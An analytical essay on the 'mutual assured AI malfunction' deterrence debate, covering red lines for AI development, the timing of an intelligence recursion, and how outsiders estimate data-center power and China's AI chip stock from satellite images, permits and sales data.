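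Missed warnings are a harder problem for the proponents. A state cannot sabotage a project it doesn't see, and a rival confident of staying hidden has little to fear from the threat. States could miss projects in any race, but some policies depend on good intelligence far more than others. A threat of sabotage protects a country only from the projects it has found, while backups, dispersed data centers and secure nuclear forces also protect it from those it missed. MAIM gives states another reason to hide their projects, since discovery would bring sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat to push rivals toward openness instead, but their reply about the race does not show that it would.

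The critics' proposals would require less of intelligence services. Abecassis would draw much earlier red lines, around the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute, and accept a delay to some of AI's other benefits. Mazarr favors mutual pledges not to attack each other's AI programs, backed by resilience against attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first. Mazarr still wants the best possible intelligence on China's program, but under his plan a mistake would be less likely to start a war.

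### What a one-in-four chance covers

Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate comes closest to an overall estimate. He gives a 70% chance that Chinese leaders would expect disempowerment, a 60% chance that they would then act effectively, and a 60% chance that the US would back down, for a combined probability of about 25%.

That figure is his probability that MAIM's dynamics will slow AI development by at least six months. It excludes sabotage that delays the Americans by a few weeks, which is much more likely. A commenter on the review, who included milder sabotage and was more confident that Chinese leaders would be alarmed, put the probability at about 60%.

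Nor is it an estimate of how well rivals can see, since intelligence mainly affects the first step. Delaney is fairly optimistic about Chinese spying there, because he doubts that American developers could keep China from following their technical work. He is less confident that Chinese leaders would draw the right conclusion from what their spies told them. Many influential people in China doubt that today's approach to AI will lead to superintelligence, and forecasting what a new technology will do is harder than tracking its development. If the first step were certain, the total would rise to

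0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36

Better intelligence might also make the second step more likely, by clarifying when to act. But much of Delaney's doubt about that step comes instead from the fear of escalation and from how far an attack on a rival's AI industry would depart from normal behavior between states.

The 25% also does not cover whether the standoff would last. Delaney thinks this depends crucially on verification, because a state that cannot confirm its rival is complying has a reason to break out first.

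## Which activity to watch, and whether seeing it leaves time to act

A state can confirm that its rival is complying only if both sides know where the limit is. Hendrycks and his co-authors give an intelligence recursion as their main example of a red line. In an appendix that MIRI quotes, they also list some critical capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research.

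### Five places to draw the line

The table lists five activities that states could watch, in roughly the order a project would reach them. The times are approximate because no project has gone through the whole sequence.

| Candidate red line | What an outsider could observe | How easily it passes for ordinary business | Time left to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of chips | Construction, power supply, cooling equipment, chip purchases | Very easily. Cloud services need the same buildings and chips. | Probably years |
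| A very large training run | Perhaps heavy, steady power use at one site | Easily. Developers train their main commercial models this way. | Months, including the testing that follows |
| A tested capability level | Published test results, or stolen ones | Easily. A better programming model is usually a better AI researcher too. | Uncertain, and possibly very little |
| An intelligence recursion | Much more compute going to internal research, and human researchers doing different work | Fairly easily. Developers already use AI heavily in research. | Disputed: weeks to years |
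| A deployed weapon | Tests, deployment or the attack itself | Hardly at all | Little or none |

Outsiders can most easily observe the activities at the top and bottom of the table. Satellites can photograph a data center, and analysts can estimate its computing capacity from its power and cooling. A weapon becomes visible when somebody tests or uses it. Training, capability tests and a recursion all happen inside computers that look much the same from outside no matter what they are running. The proponents picked one of the hardest activities to observe because they think it is the most likely to produce superintelligence.

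A tested capability level would be the most direct red line, since rivals fear what a model can do more than how its developer built it. But only someone with access to the model can test it. A government that relied on published results would miss models that developers keep private and learn nothing about a secret state project.

Even a correct and timely result might leave little time to act. Abecassis gives the example of an AI that can develop software on its own, which most people would accept. Its owner might be able to use the same AI to build a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal, and would not need a new building or more chips to do so.

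### Salami slicing

Salami slicing means advancing in steps too small to justify a response. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated it with the example of a child whose parents have told him to stay out of the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and eventually his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

Abecassis says Ukraine and Taiwan pose the same problem for deterrence today. In Delaney's version for AI, the United States slowly expands its computing capacity and training runs, so that China never sees a sudden jump that would prompt it to intervene. For example, a developer might make each training run 10% larger than the one before, while its rival would react only if a run were double the size of the previous one. After eight increases, the runs would be more than twice their original size (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), but no single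 increase would have been large enough to make the rival react.

An AI developer can cross a limit in small steps without meaning to, unlike Schelling's child, who does it deliberately. A developer releases a somewhat better model every few months because its customers want one, and its own researchers use the model too.

AI's role in AI research grew this way in 2026, and the steps have recently become larger. In a survey published in May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked people how AI tools had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that the tools had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast a multiple of 2.5 for March 2027. METR doubts that the gains were this large, because people judge their own productivity poorly. It has since collected better evidence from inside Anthropic.

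According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October, reviewing internal performance data, training compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

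METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a useful test of how well anyone can monitor such a line. METR had Anthropic's cooperation and data on unreleased models, but its estimate of the acceleration still ranges from almost no change to nearly a tripling. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A foreign spy might steal that evidence, but much of it had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it.

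Anthropic has had similar trouble with a threshold it wrote itself. Under its safety policy, the company watches for the point where it makes as much progress in one year as it would once have made in two, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces what Anthropic told investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public:

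- On October 26 it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward.
- On November 2 it added that this had already happened in the past.
- On November 10 it said that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

One day before that last filing, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, and called the assessment uncertain. The two are compatible, since the assessment concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's direction. But a foreign analyst reading both could not easily tell whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

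The date of the crossing is also in doubt. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved leaned against that view. METR published the review on November 5, just over 16 weeks after July 15.

None of this amounts to a recursion. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to replacing all its research scientists and engineers. A recursion that multiplied the pace of progress tenfold would be much easier to recognize than a doubling, but a state that waited for one would use up much of the time it had to respond.

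The visible pace of progress may also understate the change inside a developer. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling implies for the researchers. Progress comes from better algorithms as well as from more training compute, so if AI doubles the total by improving algorithms alone, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labor, and the required increase in labor is the square of the speed-up:

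2² = 4 to 3² = 9

Cotra raises this to about 10, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. These figures are uncertain, but they suggest that a rival who could measure only how fast the models improve would see that speed double when effective labor had grown about tenfold.

METR's findings also surprised people who follow the subject full time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who forecast AI progress for the AI Futures Project, a research group, calculate from METR's estimates that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress by 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. All the forecasters now expect that at some point in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, a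 company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. An intelligence service that based its plans on the best public forecasts in August would have had to revise those plans in November.

Automating AI research is also becoming an ordinary commercial goal. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement ("closing the loop") its core business plan. Beijing would have to decide whether to treat a company's growth strategy as a bid for dominance.

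### Whether a vague line can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague line can still deter. As evidence, they cite the American threat to answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and the law, which constrains people with deliberately loose words such as "reasonable". But they say that threatening sabotage over a threshold as empty as "AGI" would not shape a rival's expectations.

Delaney adds, as an example, that nobody has specified exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and that Russia is probably more cautious as a result than it would be if NATO never responded.

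NATO radar operators know roughly where a rival's jet is, and an attack on the power grid is also visible. Only the response is vague in these cases. The same is true of Taiwan. As MIRI notes, Washington practices strategic ambiguity about the island, but the implied line is the start of an attack, which would be obvious. Courts can apply a vague standard like "reasonable" because they examine the evidence after the event and can compel witnesses to testify, whereas a government considering sabotage has to judge beforehand, using whatever its spies have found.

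Vague red lines work when the watching state can see roughly where its rival stands. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to move from AI-assisted research to nearly autonomous research. If the watching state can tell the two apart, the developer's government might put the risk of sabotage at 5% before the move and 60% after it, which is a strong reason to hold back. If the watching state can't tell them apart, it has to treat them alike, and the risk might be 30% either way, so the move adds no risk. A constant 30% risk could still discourage a government from starting a project, but the United States and China both have developers well past that point.

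A state that uses early, mild sabotage to show a rival which activities it won't tolerate also needs time, because each warning may take weeks to deliver and the rival must then understand it and respond.

### The timing condition

For the threat to work, a state must be able to finish four tasks before it is too late:

time to detect + time to assess + time to decide + time to act < response window

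Suppose a state takes 8 weeks to notice that a rival has begun a recursion and 11 weeks to assess it, which is how long METR spent at Anthropic with the company's help. Leaders then take one week to decide. President Kennedy took six days in 1962 between learning of Soviet missiles in Cuba and announcing a naval blockade, and he had photographs. Acting takes 10 weeks, because the state tries mild sabotage, waits to see whether it worked and then tries something harsher. The total is

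8 + 11 + 1 + 10 = 30 weeks

The state has 22 weeks to spare if the recursion lasts a year, but if it lasts three weeks, the rival finishes before the state has noticed anything. Even a state that had watched the developer for years and had its sabotage ready might need six weeks, with two to detect, two to assess, one to decide and one to act. To act before a three-week recursion ended, it would have to rely on evidence from before the recursion began.

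Even in the year-long case, states may have too little time to respond. The response window closes when sabotage can no longer stop the project, which may happen well before superintelligence arrives. If the rival's AIs became good enough at cyber defense halfway through, the window would be 26 weeks, and the slower state would miss it by four weeks. States could also shorten the window by pausing research while continuing to add chips, because a later recursion would start with more hardware.

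Most people who give a figure expect a recursion to last months or longer. Hendrycks and Khoja expect months to years. They cite Abecassis for a recursion lasting days to weeks, but he gives no figure and says only that others find it plausible that a recursion could happen too fast for any response. Bostrom's fast takeoff is the extreme case of a short recursion.

Delaney also expects a recursion to take months to years, because AI progress has been fairly steady, though he allows that a large algorithmic breakthrough could take China by surprise. He notes a trade-off that favors the proponents, since a very slow recursion might never give its owner a decisive lead, and a state that failed to respond would then lose less. The dangerous recursions are those fast enough to produce dominance, and MAIM can handle only the slower of these.

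The AI Futures Project has revised its view of the pace of AI progress several times. Its AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025, had AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence in about a year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would stretch that year to roughly 18 months (12 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 18.5). By November, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* estimated that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

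That update also cites a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives in around a year if better software can sustain the acceleration without more chips. Cotra gets a similar answer by assuming that the acceleration compounds. Both count from late 2026, when people were still directing the research. A recursion in the strict sense would fill only the last part of that year, because AI must first become able to do all the research. If it reached that point in mid-2027, the recursion might last about 22 weeks. The slower state in the example would be eight weeks too late to act, while the prepared one would have 16 weeks to spare.

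Limited compute for experiments is the main reason to expect a slower pace, since even a hundred thousand AI researchers would have to wait for their tests to run. They should also slow down as easy ideas become scarcer. But Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The evidence so far suggests a window of months rather than weeks, but it doesn't give much confidence that this will be long enough for a state that starts preparing only when the recursion begins.

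AI research can speed up in small steps for years, none of them worth a confrontation, and then compound faster than a government can react. A state that lets the early steps pass because each one is small may miss its chance to act.

### Moving the line back

Abecassis would draw the red line at making advanced chips or concentrating compute, so that states deter advanced AI development altogether instead of interrupting it near the end. A foreign government could check for either activity without reading anyone's code, and could have years instead of weeks to act.

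An agreed limit on the number of chips would also make salami slicing harder. Eight small increases still add up to more than a doubling, but a rival could compare the total with the limit. A state enforcing the limit would not have to guess what the chips were for, because even the owner of a cloud service would break the rule by exceeding it.

That simplicity has a drawback, which Abecassis describes only as "delaying some other benefits of advanced AI". The chips that train frontier models are also used to answer customers' questions, write software and run scientific models, and a limit on their number would restrict all of this. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, and Anthropic is one of several such companies. Drawing the line at chip-making would affect even more products, because the most advanced factories also make processors for phones and laptops.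 Inspectors would have to tell these apart from AI chips.

How much users would lose depends on where states set the limit. Several companies already run clusters of more than 100,000 chips, so a limit at that size would require them to dismantle or idle equipment they have paid for. Governments usually find it harder to make a rival give something up than to stop it from taking a further step. With a limit just above today's largest sites, users would lose little at first and more each year as demand grew. That limit would also leave developers with enough compute to keep automating research, which is the danger it is supposed to prevent.

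Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a recursion proves too close to superintelligence, states could use inspections and other transparency measures to commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. They would let ordinary AI development continue and rely on inspectors to tell it from the dangerous kind, whereas Abecassis would give up some ordinary development because he doubts that states can get those inspections in time.

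Drawing the line at an early stage of AI development also makes the threat of sabotage less believable. Leaders might accept a risk of war to stop a rival whose AIs were designing their own successors, but they seem less likely to accept it over a half-built data center that might only ever serve customers. A rival that doubted the threat could keep building.

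## Data centers and energy use seen from outside

A state that wanted to enforce a limit on compute would have to measure its rival's data centers, probably without the rival's help. Private researchers already do this for much of the world's AI industry. Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centers and publishes its methods. By late November 2026, it covered 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment alone. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 19.6 GW, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW.

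The group works from commercial satellite images, local permits and news reports. A government also has its own satellites and spies, so it should be able to learn at least as much about any site it studies.

### From a news report to a chip count

Epoch AI's researchers usually start by searching company announcements, news stories and social media posts for data centers, and turn to images once they have a rough location. The New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. When they read that some were in Madison County, they scanned free satellite images for freshly cleared land, found large buildings there, and saw that they matched an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. They find some sites by accident, as when they were looking for a Meta site in Ohio and came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

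From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or a factory. The researchers tell them apart by three marks, which are most reliable in combination:

- cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, usually rectangular units with fans on top;
- backup generators, mostly diesel, in rows along the sides;
- a substation, which in the United States is an open slab covered with electrical gear and in China often stands inside a building, with only the cables showing.

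Cooling is the most useful of the three for measurement, because analysts can work back from heat to power. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI explains that the team wants to know a site's power first, since compute and cost both follow from it. Analysts count the cooling units and measure the fans, which takes images sharp enough for each pixel to cover 30 centimeters or less. A statistical model, which the group fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then gives the heat that each unit can remove:

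IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Suppose an analyst counts 55 chillers that can each remove 2 megawatts (MW) of heat, and assumes an overhead of 1.1. The site then has

55 × 2 MW ÷ 1.1 = 100 MW

of IT power. To get from power to chips, the analyst divides by the power each chip draws, multiplied by an allowance for the ordinary processors, memory and networking around it. Epoch AI often uses a combined allowance of 1.74. For a chip that draws 1 kilowatt (kW),

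100,000 kW ÷ (1 kW × 1.74) ≈ 57,000 chips

By the group's own analysis, about 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The site in the example would therefore probably hold between 41,000 chips (57,000 ÷ 1.4) and 80,000 (57,000 × 1.4).

This assumes the analyst knows which chip is inside. Usually the group has to infer it from who owns the building, when it opened and which chips that company was buying at the time. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* shows how much depends on the inference. The Nebraska site has three buildings and room for two more, and all five have the same estimated power.

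| Building | Opening | IT power | Estimated compute (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

The fifth building would have ten times the compute of the first on the same power, because chips improve. An analyst who got the chip generation wrong could easily misjudge a building's compute by more than a factor of 1.4, and could not correct the mistake from photographs of the outside.

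### How well the estimates hold up

Seven cooling towers stand beside one of the Omaha buildings, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from these details. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion. The two figures agree closely, but this tests only the cooling step. Epoch AI estimates that each building has only 79 MW of IT power, so anyone who assumed that all the cooling served the computers would have overestimated their power by a factor of more than two.

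At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the group had six sources for the total power of each building, including direct reports, the cooling equipment and the chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the group settled on 147 MW.

Its worst published mistake was at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated a power use of 1.5 GW. They noticed the error because no building of that size could use that much power. They might not have noticed an error that turned 150 MW into 300 MW.

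When the group could check its cooling model against another figure, such as a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But the researchers had tuned the model partly on those comparisons, so the errors at new sites may be larger. Based on product specifications, the estimates could be off by up to a factor of two, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

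The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee. Estimates based on the cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, while the published figure was 300 MW. The substations allowed a narrower estimate. The local utility had published the location and capacity of two of them, and a third substation, about the same size as the 150 MW one, also turned out to supply 150 MW. The author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so this was not an independent test of the method, and the narrower estimate depended on the utility having published its plans.

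The same report notes that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that analysts could hardly determine the number, type or power use of chips from satellite images. Epoch AI's work has since resolved much of their doubt about power use and some of their doubt about chip numbers. Information about chip types still comes mostly from sales data.

These errors would matter little to a government that wanted to know whether a rival had 50,000 chips or a million, but a great deal under a formal limit. If states agreed on 50,000 chips per site, an estimate of 57,000 would not prove a violation, and someone would have to count the chips on site.

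### Why unlisted does not mean hidden

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites, which had about 15% of the AI compute chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the AI compute deployed worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because Epoch AI has to estimate both the compute at its listed sites and the world total.

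The researchers have mostly looked for the largest sites, mainly in the United States, and have left out nearly all sites that opened before 2024, so no one is necessarily hiding the other 54%. Their best evidence about future construction comes from permits, which many governments do not put online.

Globaïa's *The Build-out*, which charts Epoch AI's data, counts three Chinese sites among the 86 listed at the time. But in May 2025, according to SpaceNews, the intelligence company Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, counted more than 250 AI data centers that China had built or announced. The two counts use different definitions, and some announced sites may never open, but sites that a private company can count are not well hidden.

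A short list of known data centers doesn't show that a rival is hiding nothing. To be sure, a government would have to compare all the chips the rival had obtained with those the government could place in known buildings, which requires a separate count of chips.

Analysts also don't watch the listed sites continuously. Globaïa notes that satellite images from June and November don't show a site in August, so it joins the two readings with a straight line on its chart.

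### Heat and electricity

An ordinary photograph shows that a building has fans, and an infrared image can also show whether they are running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that data centers may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips run constantly and the operator keeps cooling them.

SatVu, a British company that sells thermal images, writes in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that its satellites can show which cooling units and substations are working, and that signs of a site starting up are often visible days or weeks before the owner announces it. SatVu was addressing investors who might buy its images, and its example was a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. According to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, the picture came from an earlier satellite whose camera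 has since failed. Its replacement was launched in March 2026. A thermal image can establish that a site is busy but not that it is doing AI, because bitcoin mines and AI data centers both use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat.

Electricity use is better documented, at least where governments publish records. American operators need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and the permit documents usually list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Grid operators report large new customers. Generator capacity can understate a site's electricity use, because some of the largest AI sites now install far less backup power than they use at peak.

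Permits also do not always match what is installed at a site. In spring 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where xAI had permits for 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after local complaints, and an image from October showed 12.

Analysts who use these sources are mostly measuring capacity. Epoch AI estimates that data centers typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

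### Construction as early warning

Large data centers take long enough to build to give rivals plenty of notice. Epoch AI found that sites in its original database took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW, though the shortest time is xAI's own projection. The Federation of American Scientists says a data center typically takes 18 to 30 months to go from concept to operation. At its Omaha site, Google began clearing land in November 2021 and had the first building running by April 2024, more than 28 months later.

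The power supply may reveal a project even earlier. According to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026), companies can build a data center in one or two years, while transmission lines take longer to plan and build. A site off the grid would not give this signal.

All these periods are far longer than the 30 weeks the slower state needed in the earlier example, but they give warning only of new capacity. A rival that started an intelligence recursion in data centers it already had would not need any new construction.

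Satellite images also help check what builders say. In October 2024, Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, promised that its site in Ajman would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. On April 21, 2025, it announced that the steel structures were complete. However, an image taken on April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase. A foreign government that relied on the original announcement would have expected the site more than a year too early.

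Before the roof goes on, an analyst may also be able to tell from images of the foundations how many rows of racks the building will hold.

Forecasts based on images and permits have been useful but have tended to be too early. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five American sites to reach 1 GW of total power during 2026. A year later, it estimated that Amazon's New Carlisle site and Colossus 2 had passed that mark and that Abilene was at about 1 GW. Microsoft's site near Atlanta had 636 MW of IT power, too little to reach 1 GW even with a generous allowance for cooling, and Meta's Prometheus was not among the five largest sites. Epoch AI had also expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, but now estimates 1.1 million. Five sites are a small sample, but a government that expected a rival's capacity too early would be more prone to false alarms.

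An underwater data center may be easiest to find during construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* calculates that in most open coastal water, the heat from a large data center on the seabed would be indistinguishable from natural variation. But laying its power cable would require one of perhaps 20 to 30 suitable ships in the world, which outsiders can track. Tracking them would not reveal the site if the cable was laid before anyone was watching or alongside other commercial work.

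### What outside measurement misses

Denain and his colleagues acknowledge that they miss many sites under 100 MW, which could add up to a significant amount of compute. Ten 90 MW sites could run about 517,000 of the 1 kW chips in the example. Whether a developer could use them together depends on how well it can spread training across many sites. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for policing an AI agreement. Six rely on satellites and five on monitoring power use. None of the proposals assesses whether its measures would still work as smaller amounts of compute come to matter.

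Some data centers lack the usual visible signs. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space. Underground sites would also hide most of the signs.

The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because even a very large one may look too generic to recognize unless analysts already know where it is. Satellites would probably spot Hendrycks's data center in the desert, since little else is there. But most publicly known finds came from searches that began with a press release, a permit or a rumor, and a secret government project might produce none of these. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that satellite and infrared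 images would help find hidden data centers, especially when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

The most serious gap is that outsiders often cannot tell whose models a data center runs, because AI developers rent much of their compute and keep the terms secret. The entry for Omaha lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)", even though the researchers have followed the site's owner, power and opening dates for years.

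A satellite also cannot tell training from inference, but the two leave different patterns in a site's power use. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training runs that keep thousands of chips near full power for days or months, although a site's demand can fall to 20% to 25% of its maximum within seconds and recover just as fast. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether power-meter readings could reveal training. In a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between computing at high power and exchanging results at lower power, so the whole site's power use pulses. Inference lacks this steady rhythm. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of ordinary training runs from five-minute recordings, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

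A day contains 288 of these recordings, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at every honest site. Kimpson and his colleagues combined the evidence from successive recordings, which cut false alarms to 3 in 2,000 simulated days. But they had no measurements from a real large site, and other equipment with a regular cycle can set off the detector. The meter must also take at least two readings a second from the site's own power supply. A satellite can't do that, so the rival would have to consent to the meter or a spy would have to install it.

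Even perfect measurements of a data center's power use might not reveal an intelligence recursion. The AIs doing the research would be many copies of a finished model, so their work would be inference. They would also train models as experiments, but perhaps in many small runs, and the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues include several small training jobs even at sites that count as innocent. The recursion's power use might therefore look much like that of a busy chatbot service.

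### Beijing Military City

In January 2025, the Financial Times reported that China was building a military complex on about 1,500 acres southwest of Beijing. NDTV's *Video Shows Construction Of China's Military Site 10 Times Bigger Than Pentagon* says the newspaper relied on free European satellite images and on current and former US officials. It also says that deep holes at the site suggested workers were preparing fortified bunkers. Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon* reports that intelligence officers believed the complex could be a command bunker for use in a nuclear war.

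Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, suggested another use in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*. He writes that the complex has enough space for a huge data center, that a nearby lake could help with cooling, and that the stated military purpose would explain the guards and the digging. He found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site in his own preliminary, non-specialist review, but adds that a government committed to a covert program would try to hide the evidence.

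That last remark makes the idea very hard to disprove, because finding nothing fits it too. The size, the guards and the digging are also what anyone would expect of a command bunker, so they shouldn't change an analyst's mind. Suppose the analyst starts with a 2% chance that such a complex hides a large data center. If a careful search for cooling equipment and a large power supply would find nothing at 90% of ordinary bunkers and at half of concealed data centers, then finding nothing lowers the chance to

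(0.02 × 0.5) ÷ (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.9) ≈ 0.011

or about 1%. The inputs are invented, but the chance falls whenever a hidden data center would be more likely than a bunker to leave some trace. A new power line able to carry hundreds of megawatts would be much better evidence than the holes.

Mistaking this site for an AI project would be unusually dangerous. If the American officials are right about its purpose, an attack would hit the place from which China's leaders would command a nuclear war.

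## Counting chips

A government that suspects its rival has a hidden data center but can't find it in photographs can count the rival's chips and work out how many are not in the buildings it knows about.

Chips suit this method better than anything else AI needs. Only a few factories can make advanced chips, while a researcher can carry an algorithm abroad in their head and electricity has thousands of uses. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and SMIC, in China, makes most of Huawei's. Nvidia and its American competitor AMD also have to report their revenue to shareholders. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses reported prices and analysts' estimates to convert that revenue into chip numbers.

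Even these estimates have errors. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the vendors book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so the chips can take months more to reach a working data center. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had been counting some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice. The correction removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of its world total.

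### The sum for China

The calculation is simple:

chips made or imported − chips exported or worn out − chips in known data centers = unexplained remainder

The first part comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Its figures for legal imports are good because Nvidia designed special models for China to comply with US export controls, and nearly all sales of those models went there. Its figures for Chinese chips are based on company reports and Epoch AI's figures for Huawei. The table's smuggling figure comes from a newer estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

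For chips in known buildings, the table uses *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026). Cottier and Bye estimated the power of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from its cooling equipment and concluded that it runs about 81,000 H100-equivalents. After a broad search of China's main hubs, they found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. The table assumes that the three sites are the same size and that the estimates for them have the same errors.

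| Step | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | How many early chips went to China |
| Plus smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | How much smuggling nobody detects |
| Plus Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | How well the chips perform |
| Less exports and worn-out chips | 0 | No public estimate | Failure rates |
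| Stock in China | 2.0 million | 1.2 to 3.3 million* | |
| Less chips at the three sites | 250,000 | 110,000 to 420,000* | Which chips are inside |
| Unexplained remainder | 1.8 million | 0.8 to 3.2 million* | |

*These ranges assume that every error runs in the same direction, so they are wider than 90% ranges.

The assumption of zero failures is certainly wrong, because chips burn out. If one in ten had failed, the stock would fall by about 200,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as the three sites hold. The stock figure is also from roughly the end of 2025, while the site figures are from autumn 2026. Cottier and Bye report that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, while ChinaTalk had counted 650,000. Using the higher count would by itself add about 200,000 H100-equivalents to the stock.

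Cottier and Bye got the power of the buildings from satellite images, but they inferred which chips were inside from what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. If the sales estimates are wrong, both numbers in the subtraction are wrong.

Other methods give similar totals. A ChinaTalk colleague estimated that Chinese companies would need about 2.8 million H100-equivalents to train and run their models, which matches ChinaTalk's count when compute rented abroad is included. ChinaTalk still says it is confident only to within an order of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that China has acquired about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022, including chips it made itself. That would be about 2 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

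Official Chinese figures are similar. A reader of ChinaTalk cited a government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic, so this is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the officials used that measure. People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) gives 363,000 petaflops for Inner Mongolia alone in August 2026. Two of the three large sites are in Inner Mongolia and, by the same conversion, would make up a little under half of its total.

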